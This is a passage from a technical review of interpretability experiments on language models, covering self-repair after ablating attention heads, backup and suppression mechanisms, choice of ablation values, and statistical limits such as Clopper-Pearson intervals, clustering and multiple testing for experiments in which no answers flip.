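*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) repeated the test with single attention heads and ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with the same head's output on unrelated text and measured the effect on the logit of the correct next token over a million tokens. They define self-repair as the change in this logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

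For many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, removing the head led to partial self-repair on average. The amount of repair varied enormously from token to token, even for the same head, so the average is a poor guide to any single prompt. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the loss, and the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it.

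Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer, where only the final normalisation remains to respond. Let S be the number by which this normalisation divides the residual stream in the intact run, and S′ the number after the removal. With ΔDE for the change in the head's direct effect, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE.

Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the normalization scale falls from S to S′ and all the remaining contributions grow. If S/S′ = 1.02, a 10-logit lead of one token over another grows by 0.2 logits.

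The final normalisation can restore part of a logit, but it can't bring back the original answer once another token has overtaken it. Apart from a constant bias that some models add, it multiplies every margin by the same positive number. A margin of −0.5 becomes −0.51, so B still wins. The final normalisation therefore affects studies that measure logits or margins, but not those that only count flips.

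Rushing and Nanda estimate normalisation's share at around 30%, but warn that the number is only a rough guide. For each head, they used only the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, and they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%. Their paper gives the 30% sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect and sometimes as a share of the self-repair. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation. They mostly studied single neurons in newer models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

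Researchers can separate these parts by freezing. If they remove a head and freeze all later outputs and the final normalisation, they get the direct effect. If they then unfreeze only the normalisation, the change in the margin is the normalisation's share. If they unfreeze everything, they get the total effect. In the example above, the margins in these three cases would be −0.5, −0.51 and about 1.

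A frozen run is artificial, however, because the later layers keep the outputs they computed before the layer was removed. In the four-layer toy model, skipping layer 3 with layer 4 frozen leaves a margin of 0.5 and the answer A, although an ordinary skip gives B. Freezing shows how an effect reaches the output, but not what the model would answer without the layer.

### Backup or suppression

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, which is that later components always respond to an earlier signal in a fixed proportion, and ablation only reveals this. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

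The researchers varied the signal in these neurons on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They describe the contribution of a later component r as

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ,

where own_r is what it contributes at the halfway point and γ_r is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. For 52 of them it was negative, so they worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. However, the researchers had picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these counts don't describe the models as a whole.

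*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that looks more like a backup. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the name changes the model's margin for "Mary", which is normally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. When the researchers removed the three heads and held the backups their method had found at the outputs they produce in the intact model, the margin fell sharply.

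These results are consistent with the straight-line rule. In the backup column of the table, the later layer contributes 0 when the signal is present and 1.5 when it is gone. A line with own_r = 1.5 and γ_r = −1.5 passes through both points. But a line fits any two points, so a single removal can't show whether a component responds in proportion or switches on at some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues tested the same task with graded changes, and seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the rule.

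Still, an answer's survival may need more than one explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one after another. The backup heads contributed more and more, while the heads that suppress copied words suppressed less, until almost none of the suppression was left. Another test cut only the direct input from the removed heads to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded. The two groups therefore seem to react to different things.

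Layers also partly cancel each other's contributions when no layer has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly oppose the contribution of the layer before it. When they removed that contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer could push in the missing direction instead. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state it doesn't reach in ordinary use. The cancelling was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, so it probably matters less in tests of late layers.

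### Zero, mean and resample ablation on the same component

Ahmad and colleagues' scale also shows why different replacement values can give different results. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on a true statement and 6 on the matching false one. The halfway point is 8, and λ is half a value's distance from 8.

| Replacement | Value | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Value on another true statement | 9 | 0.5 |
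| Average over many statements | 8 | 0 |
| Value on the matching false statement | 6 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Zero ablation here pushes toward "false" four times as hard as the false statement itself does. It would be exactly neutral if the two values were 2 and −2. Resample ablation may remove almost nothing if the other prompt has the same answer. Ahmad and colleagues found that their straight-line rule holds only between −1 and 1 and that the response levels off below −1, so a value such as −4 is a poor guide to the model's ordinary behaviour.

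Rushing and Nanda compared the three replacements on one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The final normalisation scaled up the remaining contributions on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. For one head in GPT-2 Small, however, the three replacements had similar effects on the normalisation. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation.

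### Enough to restore the answer, but not necessary

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found that patching a few layers or heads could restore a behaviour, but removing the most prominent of these heads didn't stop the failure. Each prompt gave Pythia-1B eight labelled animal descriptions and a ninth to label. When all eight labels were "cat", the model never preferred "dog" for a description of a dog. In each of these prompts, Liu replaced the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 at the final position with those from a matching prompt with correct labels. Across 400 combinations of test item and example order, the average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 on the correctly labelled prompts.

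As a control, Liu patched all 560 possible three-layer sets in the 16-layer model. The sets closed 18% of the gap on average, and only 1.4% of them closed more than 80%. The original set ranked second, and all of the top ten included layer 7. The result is a probability, so it doesn't show how often "dog" overtook "cat".

No single head was a bottleneck. The best head closed 16.7% of the gap, and four heads from three layers together closed 87.6%. Liu also zeroed the heads that seemed to push most strongly toward the wrong label, and the probability of "dog" stayed near zero. The paper is inconsistent about whether this test removed two heads or all four.

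Liu attributes the failure to redundancy, meaning that other pathways compensate for the missing heads. That is plausible, but zeroing the heads also made the model worse on correctly labelled prompts, so it disrupted more than the fixation on "cat". Patching the same heads in the other direction, from the all-"cat" prompt into the correctly labelled one, would test more fairly whether the heads are necessary, because zeroing is not the reverse of the original patch.

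In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was spread over more layers. The strongest single layer closed only 6.7% of the gap, but the best five together closed 89%.

### When no single layer restores the answer

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* reports such a null result. It uses 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each run once with a right answer appended and once with a wrong one. The experiment replaces the state entering one layer of the wrong-answer run with the state from the right-answer run, then measures the fraction of the right token's lost logit that this restores.

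The average for late layers was −0.05 in LLaMA-2 13B and 0.16 in Mistral 7B, with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.96. So no layer consistently restored the right token, but the patches did have effects, since the result on individual questions typically differed from the average by almost the whole gap.

The paper leaves open whether many layers each contribute a little or whether there is a local mechanism that patching one layer at a time doesn't reveal. It suggests patching several consecutive layers to find out.

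The patches may also not have worked as intended. If they replaced the state at the position where the output is read, those near the top should have restored almost the whole logit. If the two runs differed only in their last token, such a patch should have succeeded at every depth, because the states at all earlier positions would be identical. The excluded StableLM-2 came closer to this than either of the models behind the null result. Some of the paper's sample answers are whole sentences, so the runs may have differed in more than one token, but that would not explain the low values near the top.

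### Controls for a skipping experiment

Suppose an experimenter skips layers 20 to 27 of a 32-layer model and no answer changes. The model has 25 groups of eight consecutive layers, so the experimenter can test them all, as Liu did with sets of three. If skipping most groups in the upper half also leaves the answers unchanged, the result isn't specific to layers 20 to 27. Groups that include the first layer are a poor comparison, because removing that layer usually ruins the whole output.

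Removing groups with the same number of heads can still disturb the model to very different degrees. Gong and colleagues therefore searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the original three in damage to the answer, change in the output and depth. Removing the original three exposed the known backup heads with a score of about 0.94, compared with 0.40 for the matched sets and 0.5 for chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of those particular heads, not to damage in general.

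The experimenter should also repeat the test, replacing the group's contribution with its average, with its contributions on several unrelated prompts, and with its contribution on the counterfactual prompt. If only zeros change the answer, the likely reason is that they put the model in an unnatural state. If only the counterfactual contribution changes it, the group can push the model toward another answer, but the model can reach its usual one without it. If nothing changes the answer, the answer's margin may still have shrunk. A large loss that appears only when the later layers are frozen suggests self-repair, and the next step is to remove the layers that compensated as well.

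A null result also needs a positive control, which is an intervention that should flip the answer if the code works. A state patch at the final position after the last layer can serve as this control, but it can succeed even if the code for the lower layers is faulty. The experimenter should therefore add a state patch after layer 27, at the top of the skipped group. If an earlier depth sweep on the same model found that such patches flip nearly every answer from layer 16 upward, this one should too. If it doesn't, the answers may have survived the skip only because the skip never took effect.

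## What zero changes in n prompts shows

Even if all the controls work and no answer changes, the flip rate may still be above zero. If skipping a layer group changed 5% of all answers, a test on 20 prompts would still show no change 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ is 0.36. The flip rates that a zero count can rule out depend on the number of prompts and how the experimenter chose them.

### Trials, flips and exclusions

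With greedy decoding, skipping the same layers on the same prompt gives the same token every time, apart from rounding. Running a prompt again therefore adds no information, and chance enters only through the choice of prompts. A trial is one prompt, drawn at random from a defined population and run with and without the intervention. If p is the share of that population on which the answer would flip, each trial has probability p of a flip. The number of flips X in n independent trials then follows the binomial distribution,

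P(X = k) = C(n, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of n. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, treat greedy decoding this way when they measure how often a model reproduces Wikipedia passages word for word. They report each rate with a Clopper-Pearson interval.

When a model samples its tokens at random, the same prompt can give different outputs, so each run of it is a separate trial. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) ran a single prompt many times and counted harmful outputs. In one example, they saw none at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where the model's choices are more random. The zero applied only to that prompt at that temperature.

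A flip is any change in the top token, including a change from one wrong answer to another. The experimenter has to specify whether all tokens count or only the listed options.

Experimenters should decide which prompts to exclude using only the intact runs. Suppose that skipping layers makes the model produce something other than an answer letter on 5 of 25 prompts and leaves its answer unchanged on the other 20. If the experimenter drops the five as unreadable, the result is 0 flips in 20, when it should be 5 in 25, or 20%.

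Excluding prompts, even for a good reason, also narrows the range of prompts the result covers. If the experimenter keeps only prompts that the intact model answers correctly, a zero doesn't apply to its wrong answers, which Dutta and colleagues found easier to change. Splitting the results by answer, to check whether the model has a default answer, makes each sample smaller. If twenty prompts with no changes are split into two groups of ten, for example, each group alone supports a much weaker claim.

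The limits below also assume that the prompts are unrelated and that the experimenter chose the layers before seeing the results.

### Deriving the Clopper-Pearson interval

If x of n prompts flip, the observed flip rate is x/n, but other rates could easily have produced the same count. In 1934, C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published a method for finding the range of rates that fit the data. It tests each possible rate against both tails of the binomial distribution and keeps the rates that pass both tests.

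For a confidence level of 1 − α, the upper limit U is the rate at which x or fewer flips would have a probability of only α/2. The lower limit L is the rate at which x or more flips would have that probability:

P(X ≤ x) = α/2 at p = U, and P(X ≥ x) = α/2 at p = L.

A 95% interval has α = 0.05, split into 2.5% for each tail. With 3 flips in 20 prompts, the interval runs from 3.2% to 37.9%. If the true flip rate were 37.9%, three or fewer flips would occur in 2.5% of such experiments, and that share would be smaller at any higher rate.

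This construction guarantees the stated confidence. The upper limit falls below the true rate only when the probability, at that rate, of a count equal to or lower than the observed one is under α/2. All the counts that meet this condition have a combined probability under α/2. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the interval misses the true rate with probability at most α. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual probability of a miss is usually smaller than α.

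Nobody has to solve the two equations by trial and error. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, give the limits as quantiles of beta distributions:

L = B(α/2; x, n − x + 1) and U = B(1 − α/2; x + 1, n − x),

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a Beta(a, b) variable falls with probability q. To see why, draw n random numbers evenly between 0 and 1. The number of them below p has the same binomial distribution as the flips. At least x of them lie below p exactly when the x-th smallest does, and the x-th smallest has a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution. This turns the lower tail equation into a beta quantile, and the same step with x + 1 gives the upper limit.

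### The limits when nothing flips

With x = 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper tail equation has only one term, the probability that all n prompts keep their answers:

(1 − U)^n = α/2, so U = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

An experimenter who needs only an upper limit on the flip rate can put all of α into this tail, which gives a one-sided limit of 1 − α^(1/n).

At 95%, the one-sided limit U satisfies (1 − U)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". The same steps for the two-sided limit give about 3.7/n.

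| Prompts, no flips | Two-sided 95% upper limit | One-sided 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8% | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 13 | 24.7% | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| 20 | 16.8% | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The rule comes from medicine. In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand described what doctors can infer from a series of patients without complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended 3/n to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. They call it the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, but it approximates the one-sided limit. At 100 patients, 3/n gives 3%, while the two-sided limit is 3.6%, so a report should specify which limit it gives.

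An experimenter needs 59 prompts without a flip to show with one-sided 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Two-sided 95% confidence requires 72 and 368 prompts. Halving the limit takes about twice as many prompts, so a small sample can't show that flips are very rare.

Some of the zeros reported earlier are consistent with true rates of up to about 4%. Jacopin's subject patches in the top four layers of Llama 3.2 1B changed none of 89 predictions, which gives a two-sided upper limit of 4.1%. Qwen2.5 7B showed no flips on the one-third of Deng's main pairs with the smallest dips, roughly 90 items, so the limit there is also about 4%.

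### What the 95% refers to

If many experimenters each drew a new sample of prompts and computed a 95% interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true flip rate. This doesn't mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

*The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, by the software maker GraphPad, explains that the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval gives 97.5% confidence when the count is zero. An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance that the true rate is below it and a 2.5% chance that it is above. With a zero count, the interval starts at zero, so the true rate can't be below it.

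An experimenter should choose between a one-sided limit and a two-sided interval before seeing the results. After a zero, the one-sided limit is lower, but someone who uses it only for zeros, and two-sided intervals for everything else, can miss the true rate up to 5% of the time on one side and 2.5% on the other. Guaranteed coverage then falls from 95% to 92.5%.

A Bayesian interval does give the probability that the flip rate lies within it, but it requires a prior, a distribution of plausible rates before the experiment. With no flips in 20 prompts, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average flip rate of 1/22, or 4.5%. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 100%, gives 2.4%. Both priors are considered "noninformative", and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. It recommends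 using the available knowledge openly.

According to the paper, using a cautious upper limit as an estimate can also distort later calculations. Suppose a skipping method changes no tokens in 100 trials, and an engineer uses the 3% upper limit as the flip rate. Assuming tokens flip independently, the engineer would calculate that only about 5% of 100-token answers match the full model's, and might reject the method. If the true rate is 0.1%, about 90% would match.

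Comparing upper limits with observed shares can also rank layer groups wrongly. The rule of three gives a group with 0 flips in 20 prompts an upper limit of 15%, while a group with 1 flip in 20 has an observed share of 5%. If both figures are treated as flip rates, the group without flips looks worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for encouraging this kind of inconsistency, and notes that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic.

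### Why the textbook interval shrinks to nothing

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval based on the normal distribution. With p̂ for the observed share x/n, it is

p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

If p̂ is 0, the square root in the formula is also 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether the test used ten prompts or ten million. This happens because the formula estimates spread from the sample, and a sample with no flips has no spread. Bootstrap intervals also fail, because resampling results that are all zeros produces only zeros.

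Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, report that in a test of language models on 20 tool-use questions, some normal intervals shrank to zero width and others extended past 0% or 100%. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval for large samples.) They also simulated evaluations with known true rates and found that, with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

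The normal interval does worst at low flip rates. If the true rate is 2%, 67% of samples of 20 prompts contain no flip, and the interval misses the true rate in all of them. Coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true rate, also doesn't improve steadily with sample size. Brown and colleagues calculate that for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. It drops because the extra trial moves the upper limit for samples with exactly one flip, about 15% of all samples, from just above 0.5% to just below it.

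The Wilson interval avoids the collapse by computing the spread from each candidate rate p instead of from the observed share. For zero flips, it keeps every p for which p ≤ 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives an upper limit of

1.96²/(n + 1.96²), or about 3.84/(n + 3.84).

The Jeffreys interval is the middle 95% of the posterior distribution under the Jeffreys prior, except that its lower limit is 0 when the count is 0.

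| Prompts, no flips | Normal | Jeffreys | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 21.7% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| 13 | 0% | 17.3% | 22.8% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 0% | 11.7% | 16.1% | 16.8% |
| 30 | 0% | 8.0% | 11.4% | 11.6% |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because it usually contains the true rate more often than its stated confidence level requires. Minitab, a software maker, puts the Clopper-Pearson interval's average coverage at 96.9% for samples of 50. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

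These recommendations concern all possible counts, and they are less persuasive for a count of zero, where the Jeffreys upper limit is too low. If the true flip rate were 12%, 20 prompts would show no flips 7.8% of the time, and the Jeffreys interval would then exclude the true rate. Brown and colleagues recognise this problem and offer a modified version that replaces the Jeffreys limit for zero with the Clopper-Pearson limit, 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

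When there are no flips, the Wilson interval differs little from the Clopper-Pearson interval, and its upper limit is slightly higher from about 46 prompts upward. Near zero, the Wilson interval can miss the true rate when a very low rate happens to produce one flip, because its lower limit is then too high. In the worst case, its coverage drops to about 84%.

Several statisticians who commented on the paper defended guaranteed coverage. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta pointed out that newer exact methods keep the guarantee with shorter intervals than Clopper-Pearson. But for a zero count, the Clopper-Pearson interval is almost as short, and anyone can check its limit with a calculator, so it is a sensible default.

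### Comparing two results

Suppose skipping one layer group flips 0 of 20 answers, and skipping another flips 3 of 20 on a separate sample of prompts. Fisher's exact test asks how likely such a split would be if both groups had the same flip rate. Given three flips among 40 prompts, the chance that all three fall in the second sample is

(20·19·18)/(40·39·38) = 0.115.

Counting the equally extreme split in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of 0.23. The data are therefore compatible with equal flip rates, though they don't show that the rates are equal. With 20 prompts in each sample, it takes five flips against none to reach p = 0.047.

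Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too conservative for small samples and suggest a Bayesian comparison. If all flip rates are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the second group has the higher rate is 94.7%. A two-sided 95% interval for the difference would still include zero, because excluding it requires a probability above 97.5%, so the evidence is less strong than it looks beside the p-value of 0.23. Bowyer and colleagues also cite P. M. Altham's 1969 result that Fisher's test corresponds to priors that strongly favour the opposite conclusion. With those priors, the probability is 88.5%.

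Testing both layer groups on the same prompts calls for a paired test. Prompts on which both skips flip the answer, or neither does, can't show which group matters more. McNemar's exact test therefore uses only the prompts on which just one of the two skips causes a flip. If the groups have equal flip rates, each of these prompts is equally likely to favour either group, like the toss of a fair coin. When all d of them point the same way, the two-sided p-value is

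2·(1/2)^d.

Five differences in one direction give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. So if one group never flips an answer, the other has to flip at least six for the difference to reach the usual 0.05 level, whether the test uses 20 prompts or 2,000.

Pairing doesn't make this comparison more precise, because a group without flips has none in common with the other group. It often helps in other comparisons because both groups face the same hard prompts.

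In *The Lever Is Late*, a coding agent finished 5 of 12 tasks with a late-state patch and none without it. A paired test of these results gives p = 0.0625. Even that overstates the evidence, because the researchers selected the 12 runs that the agent hadn't finished, so it was already likely to finish none without the patch.

Comparing the skipped model with the intact one needs no such test. By definition, the intact model has a flip rate of zero against itself, so a single flip that isn't due to rounding shows that the skipped layers matter for some prompts. A McNemar test compares accuracy instead, so it can miss changed answers. If six answers change from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, its p-value is 1 even though 12 answers changed.

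### From no flips to a claim about the layers

Finding no flips in a sample of 20 prompts doesn't show that the flip rate in the population is below 5%, because the one-sided upper limit on that rate is 13.9%. To claim that the flip rate is negligible, the experimenter has to choose in advance the highest rate that would still count as negligible, called the tolerance. (Statisticians call it a margin, but it is unrelated to the logit margin.) The claim holds, at the chosen confidence level, if the upper limit is below the tolerance.

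No number of prompts without a flip can establish the much stronger claim that the late layers do nothing. A contribution patch can remove most of the logit margin without flipping the answer, as with layer 4 of the four-layer toy model, and a million similar prompts would also show zero flips. Self-repair can also hide a layer's contribution, and the layer may matter for other kinds of prompts or for later tokens. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about memorisation, that failing to extract a passage from a model is not evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

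The right tolerance depends on the experiment. Jin and colleagues found that rounding alone changes 0.25–0.33% of tokens, so a tolerance below that makes little sense unless the experimenter controls for rounding. Even a limit of 0.3% would take 998 prompts without a flip. A limit of 13.9% would not show that the skipped group matters less than a typical single layer, since deleting one layer may change 5–28% of top tokens in the small models that Lad and colleagues tested.

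The acceptable flip rate also depends on the purpose. A rate of 5% may be low enough for a study of one-letter answers, provided the flips aren't all on one important type of question. It is far too high for generating long texts, because the changes add up over many tokens.

Requiring no flips at all also makes the test easy to fail. If the true rate is 1%, well below a tolerance of 5%, a test of 59 prompts has only a 55% chance of showing no flips. A larger test can allow one or two and still keep the one-sided upper limit below 5%:

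| Flips allowed | Prompts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The experimenter has to choose one of these designs before starting. Extending the test to 93 prompts after seeing a flip in the first 59 would give the model two chances to pass.

### When no answer survives

The same formula applies when every answer flips. The number of unchanged answers is then zero, so the upper limit for the rate of unchanged answers is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), and the lower limit for the flip rate is (α/2)^(1/n). Nazeri and colleagues give both versions. If an intervention flips 13 of 13 answers, the flip rate is at least 75.3% by the two-sided limit and 79.4% by the one-sided one. This doesn't show that the intervention always flips the answer, since it might fail on up to a quarter of the prompts in the population.

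The limits apply only if the result could have been different. Patching the state at the final position after the last layer always works, so an interval around that 100% would be meaningless.

By these limits, the evidence from Jacopin's couplets is also weak. Skipping layers 22 to 25 cut the rhymes from 2 in 10 to none, but zero rhymes in ten couplets are compatible with a rhyming rate of up to 30.8%, which is higher than the intact model's 20%. In a paired comparison, two couplets that stopped rhyming and none that started give p = 0.5.

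With only layers 24 and 25 skipped, the model rhymed in 8 of the 10 couplets. If it kept both of its original rhymes and gained six, McNemar's test gives p = 0.031. If it lost both and gained eight, p is 0.11. Both cases give the same total, so readers can run the test only if the researcher publishes the result for each couplet.

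## Related prompts, many layers tested, and stopping early

With no flips in 100 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the flip rate is 3.0%. That limit holds if the prompts are unrelated and the experimenter chose both the layers and the number of prompts beforehand. Layer-skipping experiments often break at least one of these conditions, and the flip rate could then be well above 3%.

### Prompts from the same template

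Researchers often write prompts by filling different words into a template, such as "The capital of ___ is". If skipping a layer changes the model's next token on one of these prompts, it will probably do so on others too. At the extreme, 100 runs of a single prompt with greedy decoding amount to one trial. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, treats repeated outputs for one item as a cluster even when the model samples its tokens.

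Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a likely reason why prompts from one template behave alike. They gave GPT-2 Small 1,000 prompts that call for a singular or plural verb, and looked for the circuit behind each answer, meaning the connections that contribute most to it. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. GPT-2 Small is an old model and the study didn't count flips, but skipping or replacing a layer that matters to only one of two circuits would flip answers in only some of the templates.

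Survey researchers correct for such clusters with the design effect. This is the variance of an estimate from the clustered sample, divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives the formula

design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1),

where k is the number of prompts per template. The correlation ρ is 0 if prompts from one template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always flip together. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

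With 100 prompts in ten templates and a correlation of 0.5 within each template, the design effect is 1 + 0.5·9 = 5.5. The 100 prompts are then equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and if none flips, the upper limit on the flip rate is about 15%.

| Correlation within templates | Design effect | Effective number of prompts | One-sided 95% limit, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 3.0% |
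| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18 | 15.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 25.9% |

These limits are approximate because the design effect compares variances, while the limit depends on the probability of seeing no flips in a sample. Suppose a quarter of all templates flip on 57% of their prompts and the rest never flip. The correlation is then about 0.5, and an exact calculation gives a limit of 14.9%. Bowyer and colleagues use a model for clustered questions that draws each cluster's rate from a beta distribution. With the same correlation, that model gives a limit of only 10%.

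A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for clusters. On DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large. Squaring this gives a design effect of 9.3, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88 and the implied correlation about 0.3. These figures come from accuracy scores, so the correlation between flips could differ.

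An experimenter who sees no flips can't estimate the correlation from those results, because they don't vary. Miller's clustered standard error is zero, and so is the width of a bootstrap interval, even if the bootstrap resamples whole templates. The estimate has to come from other data, such as results for a layer group that does flip some answers on the same templates.

Treating the template as the unit avoids having to make an estimate. The experimenter counts a template as flipped if any of its ten prompts flips. If none of the ten templates flips, the upper limit on the share of templates that flip is 25.9%. This limit also holds for the share of prompts that flip, because a template's flip rate can't exceed its chance of at least one flip in ten. Writing 100 templates and using one prompt from each is better still, because it brings the limit back to 3.0%.

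Experimenters also need to record which template each prompt came from. *Differential associations of the timing and amount of social media use*, a survey of students at ten institutions in Pakistan, didn't record each student's institution, so nobody could later estimate the correlation between students at the same institution. Even a correlation of 0.02 would have reduced the effective sample from about 364 students to 213.

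Clustering matters only if the templates represent a wider range of wordings. The 3.0% limit is valid if the experimenter wants to know only about these ten templates and draws prompts at random within them.

### Testing every layer

Suppose an experimenter skips each of 32 layers in turn on the same 100 prompts, and skipping any one layer flips 3% of answers across the population of prompts. Each layer has a 4.8% chance of showing no flips in the sample. If the results were independent across layers, there would be a 79% chance that at least one layer shows none. A 95% upper limit on the flip rate, calculated for a single layer, is therefore too low for a layer that stands out among 32.

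The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 0.05/32 in place of 0.05, a layer with no flips in 100 prompts has an upper limit of

1 − (0.05/32)^(1/100) = 6.3%.

All 32 limits then hold at once with 95% confidence, even though the layers share the same prompts. The experimenter needs 213 prompts without a flip to bring the limit back to 3%.

Adding more candidates raises the limit slowly. A 32-layer model has 528 possible groups of consecutive layers, counting single layers, and testing them all raises the limit only to 8.8%. But the count has to include every group the experimenter tried, even those later dropped.

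### Choosing a layer group and testing it on the same prompts

When an experimenter picks a layer group for its good result and then reports that result, the group looks better than it is. Suppose that skipping any of the 25 groups of eight consecutive layers in a 32-layer model flips 5% of answers. On 20 prompts, each group has a 36% chance of showing no flips, so about nine groups will show none. An experimenter who picks one of those nine will report a flip rate of 0%, although the true rate is 5%.

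In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the choice of prompts affects which connections in a model are selected as important. They resampled the same data 100 times and selected the most important connections each time, using GPT-2 Small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters. On average, two selections shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Part of this instability comes from the fast approximation used to score the connections. But even exact scores varied across inputs in GPT-2 Small, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean.

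Testing the chosen group on held-out prompts, which played no part in the choice, removes this advantage. If the group flips 5% of answers, 100 new prompts will show at least one flip 99.4% of the time. If they show none, the ordinary 3.0% limit applies without correction, since the experimenter tests only one group on them. The held-out prompts should come from new templates, because prompts from the old ones may reproduce the chance result that led to the group being chosen.

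The experimenter could also use all the prompts for the search and apply the Bonferroni correction. With 200 prompts and 25 groups, zero flips would give a limit of 3.1%. Choosing the group on 100 prompts and testing it on the other 100 gives a limit of 3.0% with about half as many runs. A held-out set also works when nobody knows how many groups the search considered, which often happens when the search is automated or informal.

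### Stopping at a convenient moment

The previous section gave three designs for showing that a flip rate is below 5%: no flips in 59 prompts, at most one in 93, or at most two in 124. If the true rate is exactly 5%, each design has at most a 5% chance of passing. Suppose an experimenter starts with 59 prompts, extends the test to 93 if it fails, and extends it to 124 if it fails again. The three stages add 4.8, 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points to the chance of passing, for a total of about 9%, and an experimenter who could keep extending the test forever would eventually pass.

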